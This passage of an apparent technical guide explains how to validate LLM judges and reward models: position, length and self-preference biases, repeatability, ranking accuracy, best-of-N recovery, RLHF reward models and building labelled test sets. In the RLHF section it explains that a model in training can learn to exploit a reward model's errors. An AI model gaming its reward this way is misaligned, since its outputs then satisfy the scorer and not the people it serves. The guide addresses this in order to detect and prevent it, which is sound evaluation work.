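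*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) found clear length effects in Llama 3.3 70B, one of the same judges. The study compared four open judges with human experts on scientific questions whose answers cite research papers, using 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA. For each judge, the researchers fitted a regression that estimates how much one feature of an answer changes its chance of winning while holding the other measured features constant. These features included length, the number of citations, and how evenly the citations were spread across sources.

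The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature rises by one standard deviation. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Feature | Humans | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied citations (SciArena) | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations (SciArena) | -3.5 | -2.1 | – | – | -12.8 |
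| Greater length (ResearchQA) | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | – |

The judges' biases differ from each other's as well as from people's. Someone who chose the Skywork judge because it showed no preference for longer answers would also get a much stronger bias against citations than the experts had. Hou and colleagues argue that such differences can be missed when agreement with humans is reported as a single figure, so a team should check which biases it can accept.

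A preference for longer answers isn't always a bias, because human experts sometimes share it. On ResearchQA, the experts favoured longer answers more strongly than any of the judges did. On SciArena, length had no significant effect on the experts, but the three general-purpose judges still preferred longer answers. A judge with a fixed preference for length can't match both groups of experts. The ResearchQA figures are rough because they come from only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models. The study as a whole shows only correlations.

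When Hou and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the judges not to favour longer answers, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. Adding an instruction may therefore do little to remove a bias.

To test whether references affect the judges' preferences, the team also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair but left its text unchanged. Wrong publication years or shuffled words in the titles made all four judges less likely to prefer the answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Plausible wrong years reduced the preference more than impossible future years did, so the judges weren't simply penalising the most obvious errors. Swapping the web addresses among the references, which would send a reader to the wrong papers, changed the preference by only 2 to 4 points. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they had to react mainly to how the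 references looked.

### Reversing the order of the answers

To test for position bias, the tester has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. The reversal rate, or flip rate, is the share of pairs for which the judge picks a different answer when the order is switched.

The tester should also record the direction of the reversals. Leaving ties aside, let f₁ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first position both times, and f₂ the share in which it picks the second position both times. Then

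reversal rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ - f₂| / 2

Position bias here is the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and changes its preferred answer on 20 of them. If it picks the first position both times on 18 of those pairs and the second position both times on the other 2, the first position wins 116 of the 200 verdicts, or 58%, and the position bias is 0.08. If the 20 reversals split evenly between the two positions, the position bias is zero, but the judge is still unreliable on a fifth of the pairs.

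The reversal rate also limits accuracy. On a pair with one right answer, a judge that reverses its choice when the answers are swapped is right once and wrong once. A judge with a reversal rate of 20% can therefore be right in at most 90% of its judgments over both orders, and it can be right both times on at most 80% of pairs.

The table shows results for seven of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Test-retest reliability and position bias are from MT-Bench.

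| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Position bias | Reversals, MT-Bench | Reversals, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
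| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Harder questions made most judges less stable. In the paper's full table, ten of 17 judges have a reversal rate at least 1.5 times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, although the text reports only seven. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lower rates on MT-Bench but reversed its choice on a quarter of the JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more stable on the harder test. A team that measures order effects on easy chat questions could therefore badly underestimate them for harder work.

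Minimax M2.7 shows why measuring position bias alone isn't enough. It favours neither position by much, yet it reversed its choice on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped. Some of these reversals had nothing to do with order, because Minimax sometimes changed its verdict when it was given exactly the same input again. Its individual runs matched its majority verdict 94.3% of the time. With three runs per item, this implies that two identical runs would differ on roughly 11% of items, so more than half of the reversals could be run-to-run variation. A tester can separate the two causes by comparing the reversal rate with the rate at which verdicts change when the order stays the same.

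### Why a biased judge can be perfectly repeatable

Unlike Minimax, Qwen 3 8B, the earlier example of a consistent but biased judge, reversed its verdicts almost entirely because of answer order. By the same estimate, two identical runs differed on only about 1% of items.

A constant bias doesn't reduce repeatability, because it affects every run in the same way. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdicts every time it sees the same pairs in the same order. If the right answer is equally likely to be in either position, the judge is right half the time. Repeating the test in the same order can't reveal this bias, but swapping the answers can, because the judge then reverses every choice.

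For the same reason, running a biased judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces only random errors, not the bias. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results does help with order bias.

The figures for Qwen's bias and reversals are not quite consistent. The paper's definition of position bias implies that one position won 69% of the time. Without ties, Qwen would then have reversed its choice on at least 38% of pairs, twice the reported 18.9%. The published bias may instead be the gap between the two positions' shares of wins, in which case the favoured position won about 60% of the time and nearly all the reversals went in the same direction. Ties may also explain some of the mismatch. On either reading, Qwen is the most biased judge in the table.

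A judge that scores one answer at a time can't have position bias, but can still be consistently wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small judges that can run on a user's own computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100, using the same instructions each time. Nine people also scored every answer.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
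|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over human scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA was the more repeatable judge but agreed less with people, and its average score was 23 points too high. The human scores were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, so disagreement among the raters can't explain the judges' low correlations with human scores. Length explains little of this either. When Tiwari controlled for length, the correlation with human scores fell slightly for LLaMA, to 0.265, and rose slightly for Qwen, to 0.364.

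The averages again hide large differences between subjects. On maths answers, the correlation with human scores was 0.506 for Qwen and 0.026 for LLaMA, while on instruction following it was 0.154 for Qwen and 0.462 for LLaMA. Each subject had only 60 answers. All the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a model first released in 2019, so the correlations may differ for a modern chatbot's answers.

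### Edits that should not change the verdict

A judge may repeatedly give the same verdict on identical text but change it when someone adds a few blank lines. Different models lay out their answers differently, so this sensitivity could unfairly favour one model over another. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that automates tests for this sensitivity.

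The tool uses a language model to edit a set of answers. Some edits should leave the score unchanged: adding blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrasing, or making the answer longer or shorter without changing its content. Another edit rewrites the answer so that it deserves the opposite label. If the judge still gives the original label, it isn't responding to the content. The tool also repeats identical items and can create answers for each level of a grading scale. A second model can check the edits, and a person can then accept, correct or reject each one.

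Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often the four judges gave the expected score, on average. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, judges give a yes-or-no verdict about misuse or harm, while on Persuade they grade a school essay from 1 to 6.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
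| Formatting only (three kinds) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite label | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev's team conclude that formatting changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, but the results are more mixed when compared with scores on unchanged answers. On HarmBench, formatting lowered the scores and paraphrasing didn't. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than any kind of formatting. On Persuade, the judges gave the expected grade to only 37.5% of unchanged essays, so the low scores after formatting changes mostly reflect a problem that was already there. The Persuade test also requires an exact match on a six-point scale, so a judge that is always one grade off would score zero.

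The low scores in the last row may mean that judges often missed a complete reversal of the content, which would be more serious, or that the edits were faulty. GPT-4o-mini had to write the harmful versions, and safety training can make a model refuse or soften such a task. The human reviewers accepted all the edits for these three benchmarks, but for a fourth, AgentHarm, they had to correct 14 of the 16 records of AI agents that a model had edited to contain violations. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the editing model's safety restrictions.

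No judge did well on every test. On those agent records, Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet, missed 5 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 acceptable records. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 2 violations but wrongly flagged 4 acceptable records. Llama 4 Maverick tied for first on the agent records, had the best average on FORTRESS and HarmBench, and was close behind Gemini on Persuade. It also cost a fraction of what the others did.

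The samples are too small to rank these judges with any confidence. The first three benchmarks used ten original answers each, and a score of 80% on ten items has a standard error of about 13 points. The tool is more useful than these first results because a team can run it on a few hundred of its own answers, compare each edited answer with its original, and count how many more verdicts change than when the judge simply grades the same answers again.

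### A judge's preference for its own answers

Teams often use one model both to answer questions and to judge the answers. Feuer and colleagues list LLM judges' preference for the style of their own output as a known bias. Hiding the models' names doesn't fully remove this bias, because the judge may still favour wording and layout like its own.

But a judge that often prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may really be better. A strong model should beat a weak one in a fair comparison, even when the strong model is the judge. The raw rate at which a judge picks its own answers therefore reveals little. A better measure is

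excess self-preference = share of own answers the judge prefers - share an independent reference prefers

Suppose a judge prefers its own answer to a rival's in 70% of comparisons. If experts who don't know which model wrote which answer prefer it in 68%, nearly all of the judge's preference is deserved. If they prefer it in only 50%, the 20-point gap needs another explanation. The judge may favor its own answers as such, or it may favor any long or heavily formatted answer, including its own. Comparing answers of similar length and format would help to distinguish these two causes.

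When the correct answers are known, a tester can count how often a judge picks its own answer in pairs where that answer is wrong. The tester should also give the same pairs to other judges, because some models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, as the coding results for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. If only the model that wrote the wrong answers keeps choosing them, self-preference is a likely explanation. JudgeBench can't be used for this test because the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

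## Matching the test to what the judge will be used for

Different uses of a judge need different abilities. A judge that ranks whole models has to be right on average over many prompts and treat every model alike. One that picks the best of several responses to a prompt has to detect small differences between them. One that supplies the reward for training has to keep giving sensible scores as the model changes in response to them. A judge can do well at one of these and badly at another, so a team should test it on a task that resembles the planned use.

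### Ranking whole models

To rank models, a team runs the judge on each model's answers to the same prompts and averages the results. Mistakes on individual answers can cancel out in the average, but only if they affect all the models equally.

Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 55% of prompts. One judge agrees with people 80% of the time, and its errors are random. It picks A on 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% of prompts, so A still comes first, though the team needs more prompts to be sure. A second judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but all its errors favour B. It picks A on only 45% of prompts, so B comes first, and adding prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain.

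*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well judges rank models. It used 48 judges: eight reward models, and ten general models prompted in four ways each. Every judge scored the answers of 63 models to 500 hard prompts. The study then compared each judge's ranking of the models with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning it put about 91% of the pairs of models in the same order as the voters. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4o at 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench did not always rank models better.

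Two traits helped to explain which judges ranked models well. The first was bias for or against particular models, measured as the gap between a model's win rate according to the judge and according to people. Most judges overrated Athene-70B and often ranked it first. They underrated an older GPT-4, which people ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38 among the judges. The more a judge's bias varied from model to model, the worse its ranking tended to be (a correlation of -0.56).

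The second habit was exaggerating the gap between models. Where people preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This makes the reported win rates wrong but keeps the models in the same order, and it can help a team find the better model from fewer prompts. Judges that exaggerated more also tended to rank models better (a correlation of 0.55). An accuracy score on single items would not show either habit.

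The wording of the request mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Judges that gave each answer a number or a grade such as "good" generally ranked models better than judges that compared each answer with one from a fixed older model. This isn't strong evidence against comparisons in general, because using a fixed opponent causes its own problems. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Progress Illusion* that two weak models will both lose nearly every comparison with a much stronger one, so the judge can't separate them. They also found this problem with human votes. When they ranked models using only the votes against one fixed opponent, the correlation with the full Chatbot Arena ranking was below 0.6 for every opponent they tried.

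*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that treating every model alike can be enough for a judge to rank them correctly when answers have two quality levels, such as right and wrong, but not when they have three or more. Suppose answers are worth 0, 1 or 2 points. All of model A's answers deserve 1, while 60% of model B's deserve 2 and the rest deserve 0, so B should win with an average of 1.2 to A's 1. If the judge gives half of the 1-point answers a 2 and makes no other mistakes, A's average rises to 1.5 and A wins. The judge applied the same standard to both models, but only A gave the 1-point answers that it overrated.

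### Newer judges and closer contests

The human votes behind JuStRank came from different prompts than the judges saw. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) avoided this by having five judges assess 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that already had a human vote. The comparisons covered nine models, which form 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
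|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because the judges could declare a tie, while Han and Kim had excluded every human vote for a tie. The judges' tie rates imply that Flash-Lite agreed with the voter on about 70% of the comparisons it decided, and Luna on about 54%. Flash-Lite almost reproduced the human ranking despite its disagreements with individual voters.

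Two cheap models matched the human ranking better than Opus 5.5 did. Han and Kim caution that this means the two models' preferences are closer to the voters', not that their verdicts are more correct. With only nine models, the order of the judges is also uncertain.

Collecting more verdicts helped only when the judge already tended to prefer the model that people preferred. On 23 pairs of models where people had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts to match the human result reliably on 22 pairs. On eight pairs, it took 50 or more human votes to reach that result reliably. Opus failed to match the human result reliably on eight pairs and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples tested.

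Teams without human labels sometimes check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs with a statistically significant human preference. Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. When they accepted Luna's conclusions only if Haiku agreed, seven of the remaining eight were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion. Checking Haiku against Flash-Lite caught no errors, because both were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one. A team that sees two judges agree can't tell whether the second judge has helped screen out errors, as Haiku did for Luna, or added nothing, as with Haiku and Flash-Lite.

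Rankings, like single verdicts, are less reliable when the models are close in quality. Xu, Gaur and colleagues examined AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a judge compares models with a fixed opponent. Its length-adjusted version had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with Chatbot Arena over all pairs of models, which means it put about 93% of pairs in the same order. For pairs whose AlpacaEval scores differed by less than two points, as is typical of the improvements papers report, tau was only 0.20, or about 60% of pairs. For Arena-Hard, the test used in the 2024 style experiments, tau fell from 0.77 to 0.21.

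Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the human ranking of two nearly equal models is uncertain too. But success at separating strong models from weak ones doesn't show that a judge can detect a small improvement. A team that wants to compare versions of its own model should test the judge on pairs of nearly equal versions, with enough human votes on each pair to establish which is better.

A judge that produces a good ranking can still give poor verdicts on single items. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of this for judges of search results and recommends also checking agreement on individual labels. Individual verdicts matter most when a team uses them to choose between responses.

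### Picking the best response to one prompt

In best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest, so the judge never has to compare responses to different prompts. But people often check such a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset, which gives it credit for identifying which prompts got better responses.

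Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how misleading this can be on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, three of them from the same 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the dataset. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. To see how useful the scores were for selection, Landesberg calculated

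recovery = (judge's picks - random picks) / (best responses - random picks)

where each term is the average quality of the responses chosen in that way. A recovery of 0% means that the judge is no better than a random choice, and 100% means that its picks are as good as the best available. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, where guessing would get about 25%.

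In Landesberg's example, four responses to one prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking the best response gives 0.90, while picking at random gives about 0.74 on average. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the possible gain of 0.16 is lost. A judge that always picked the second-best response would get 0.70, which is worse than chance.

Now suppose a harder prompt gets four responses with qualities near 0.30, and the judge gives all of them the same low score. Over the eight responses, the judge's scores correlate strongly with quality because they are higher for the prompt with better responses. But they don't help choose a response to either prompt.

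To separate the two abilities, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. The correlation between GPT-5's deviations and the reference deviations was only 0.27. Most of the variation was between prompts, with 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The overall correlation combines the two parts:

r_overall = sqrt(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + sqrt(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

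With r_within at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about the prompts. A judge with the same spread of scores but no ability to tell the four responses apart could still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
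| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation puts these five judges in the right order, so it has some use for choosing between them, but it is a poor guide to how much a judge will help. Claude Sonnet 4's overall correlation is only a quarter higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but its recovery is twice as high. GPT-5.2's figures are so far above GPT-5's that they may partly reflect how the reference scores were made. Landesberg takes those scores as given and treats them as a proxy for quality. A separate test on maths problems with known answers avoids that doubt, and recovery was also modest there, at 30%.

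The choice of candidates can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, but it was no better at separating the four similar responses. A test for best-of-N selection should therefore use responses from the same system, at the same settings, that will generate the candidates in actual use. Landesberg tried this with four responses from a single model and found a recovery of only 2.2%, though on just 24 prompts.

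### Ties and direct comparisons

Ties explain much of GPT-5's low recovery. It could have given any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt got equal scores 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the reference scores. In a 500-prompt sample, at least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts, so the final choice nearly always depended partly on chance.

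Rescaling the scores can't break ties, because equal scores stay equal. Averaging five repeated scores for each response cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation, collecting extra scores only when the top two responses were close achieved nearly all of that gain with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

A direct comparison forces the judge to look for a difference. Landesberg asked GPT-5 which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs, then compared its verdicts with those implied by its separate scores for the same responses. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of the 3,662 pairs where its separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed. Its accuracy on these pairs was 78.5%, so it could often detect a difference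 that its separate scores didn't show. Accuracy was 66.3% when the gap in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large.

These results overstate the benefit of direct comparison for most systems. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad response, which raise the recovery figure, and choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. In a stricter test, the judge compared every pair among four responses, which takes six comparisons per prompt. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with direct comparison for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used at least twice as many tokens.

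The stricter test is small, and GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was nearly four times as high there as in the main study, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Together they give a team reason to try both formats with its own judge and value of N before choosing one.

### When a benchmark predicts best-of-N results

RewardBench 2 avoids the problem of variation between prompts because judges choose among responses to the same prompt. Malik and colleagues checked whether its scores predict success at best-of-N selection. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks.

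This strongly supports using the benchmark to draw up a shortlist. Among the domain scores, factuality had the highest correlation with the overall result, and maths was a particularly good guide to results in maths and coding. Prediction was weaker for instruction following and for PopQA, a test of factual recall.

However, the test conditions favoured a high correlation. The 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. Malik's team also deliberately chose a weak generator, because when they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of response mattered less and revealed less about the reward model. A team with a strong generator should select prompts on which its responses vary in quality, and check whether the benchmark's ranking still holds on those prompts.

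### Supplying the training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Errors matter more here than in selection, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. For example, if the reward model overrates confident claims, the trained model may learn to make more of them.

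The direct test is to train a model with each candidate judge and compare the results, but this is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to find out which cheaper tests predict the outcome. They built these tests into a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

They began with 8,000 prompts and 16 responses to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the "chosen" response, and one drawn at random from that model's ranking became the "rejected" one. The team then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained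 models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

The nine trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, give or take about 10 points each. On the usual Arena scale, that 44-point gap means the top model would win about 56% of comparisons with the bottom one. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model's 1178. The top and bottom models clearly differ, but the margins of error of most neighbours in the ranking overlap.

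In this experiment, a reward model's rank on RewardBench correlated negatively with its rank by training results. Frick and colleagues had picked popular, high-scoring reward models from RewardBench, so the differences between them were small, and the result doesn't show that a low score is a good sign. Gera and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may also arise because developers tune new reward models to do well on RewardBench.

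The best predictor of how well a judge would train a model was its accuracy on individual human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Its ability to rank whole models, measured on the same data, had almost no correlation with the outcome. Success on a ranking test like JuStRank is therefore weak evidence that a judge will train a model well. How well preference accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the goal, because both the test and the final result were based on Chatbot Arena votes. Correctness labels might predict better if the goal were a model that solves more problems.

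A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues put the scores for categories such as maths, coding and hard prompts on a common scale, then compared how well each reward model's lower, middle and higher scores predicted the outcome. The correlation for accuracy was highest near the low end, at 0.80. They attribute this to the fact that a model in training can exploit a weakness in any category, even if the reward model is good at everything else.

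The idea is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to establish it. With a sample this small, a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the study can't distinguish 0.77 from 0.80. The team also tried many combinations of measures and categories, and the best of many will look good partly by chance. All nine runs started from one base model and used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses. Results may differ for methods in which the reward model keeps scoring new responses during training.

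Malik and colleagues used one such method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and measured the trained models on nine tests, on which the starting model averaged 54.1. The table shows five of the reward models, all trained from versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

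| Reward model built on | Preference data used to train it | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only (a deliberately poor version) | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

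RewardBench 2 identified the very bad reward models, and the worst one made the trained model much less capable. Above a moderate score, though, the trained models' performance levelled off. Nine reward models from the Tulu line that had been trained on similar prompts scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better trained model than the highest-scoring one.

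The reward model in the first row had the highest benchmark score and best-of-N result of the 17, but PPO with it barely improved on the starting model. Malik's team attribute this to lineage, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model but were trained differently after that. All three reward models built on the Instruct version gave poor PPO results, from 54.5 to 56.4, and further runs with a weaker penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also did worse than the main group, scoring 57.0 and 58.5.

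Three runs with one other lineage are weak evidence for a general rule, and the experiment doesn't explain why lineage would matter so much. Perhaps a reward model separates some models' responses better than others'. Malik and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary among the trained model's own responses. If those scores are nearly the same, they give little guidance on which responses to prefer, much like ties in best-of-N selection.

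Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's data and training method to a model from the same lineage as the one they want to improve, instead of using the finished reward model. Before a full training run, a team can sample responses from its own model, check whether the candidate reward models rank them correctly in each category, and do short trial runs with the best few. Sampling again during training would show whether the chosen reward model still ranks the responses correctly as they change.

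## Building the test sets and their labels

No public benchmark matches a team's task exactly, so the team has to build part of the validation suite itself. It needs to know which mistakes to catch before it can choose test items.

### From the decision to the items

The first step is to write down what will happen after each verdict and which errors would do the most harm. Suppose an online pharmacy has a chatbot that uses medicine leaflets to answer customers' questions, and wants a judge to check each answer before the customer sees it. If the judge passes an answer with the wrong dose, a customer could come to harm. If it blocks a good answer, a pharmacist has to spend a few minutes writing a reply.

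The second step is to turn those errors into a list of dimensions. The pharmacy needs to know whether the judge detects unsafe advice, needless refusals, confusing wording and answers that contradict the leaflet. It doesn't need to test for creativity. It also doesn't need to test for position bias, because its judge will grade one answer at a time.

Public benchmarks are useful for the third step, making a shortlist. The pharmacy could start with 20 candidate judges, look up their scores on document-based questions and safety, and keep the best four or five. It should drop only judges that score far below the others, since small gaps are often noise.

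The team then collects items from the real system, or from a trial version if the system hasn't launched. A random sample shows how the judge will do on ordinary traffic, but it may contain hardly any wrong doses, so the team also has to search for rare errors or create them. The team should keep the results from the two groups separate, because a combined average wouldn't show how well the judge does on either one.

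The next step is labelling. The right source for a label depends on the dimension:

| Dimension | Items | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Right and wrong answers from the models the judge will grade | A program, an answer key, or a reference answer that an expert has checked |
| Safety | Harmful, borderline and ordinary outputs | Trained annotators who apply a written policy |
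| Style | Matched pairs that differ in length, format or tone | Known correctness where one answer is wrong; otherwise the preferences of intended users |
| Answer order | The same pairs with the answers swapped | None needed: the same answer should win |
| Repeatability | Exact copies | None needed: the verdict should stay the same |
| Fitness for use | Outputs that resemble the judge's real workload | The result the team wants, such as the response an expert would choose |

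Finally, the team sets some of the labelled items aside and doesn't look at them until it is ready to make its choice.

Consistency statistics can mislead when used in place of labels, though skipping the labels would save work. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a reliability figure depends partly on which answers the judge happened to score. Its recommended report includes how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers, both overall and for each checklist item.

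### Getting usable labels from people

A team could copy the labelling procedure from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Its 15 annotators first worked through five training examples, and a lead annotator checked their understanding before giving them real items. For each pair, they read both responses, checked facts where necessary, chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote down their reasons. A second person then reviewed the work.

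Each item took 12 minutes on average, and pay averaged $25 an hour. At those rates, 600 items would take 120 hours and cost $3,000, not counting the review.

Only one person labelled each pair before the review, so Mikhailov and colleagues can't measure how often two annotators would have agreed. On naturalness, annotators declared a tie on 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. On truthfulness, ties ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. The responses differed between languages, but gaps this large suggest that the annotators also had different ideas about when to call a tie. Written instructions should explain how big a difference has to be before it counts, and two people should independently label at least a sample of the items.

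### Why each dimension needs its own items

Labelling the same pairs on every criterion produces very little evidence on some criteria. In *PRIMEAPE*, 94.6% of the safety labels are ties, because ordinary requests rarely lead to harmful answers. Only about 119 of the 2,205 pairs can test whether a judge picks the safer response. On a score that gives equal weight to each possible label, eight of the 12 judges did no better on safety than a rule that always answered "tie".

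Shared items also make it hard to tell whether a judge can separate the criteria. Annotators preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another in only 10.2% of the pairs. In the rest, a judge could apply a single overall preference to every criterion without contradicting the annotators about which response was better.

Judges may well mix criteria that they are asked to score separately. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2024 style experiments, examined four judges that scored answers from Arena-Hard Auto on the same five criteria, from correctness to style. Although the prompt told the judges not to mix the criteria, the correlation between most pairs was above 0.93, so the five scores together contained little more information than one.

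Part of that correlation probably comes from the wide range of models under comparison, from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4.

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their own scores on the five criteria. They fitted the equation

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + ... + b₅ × style + error

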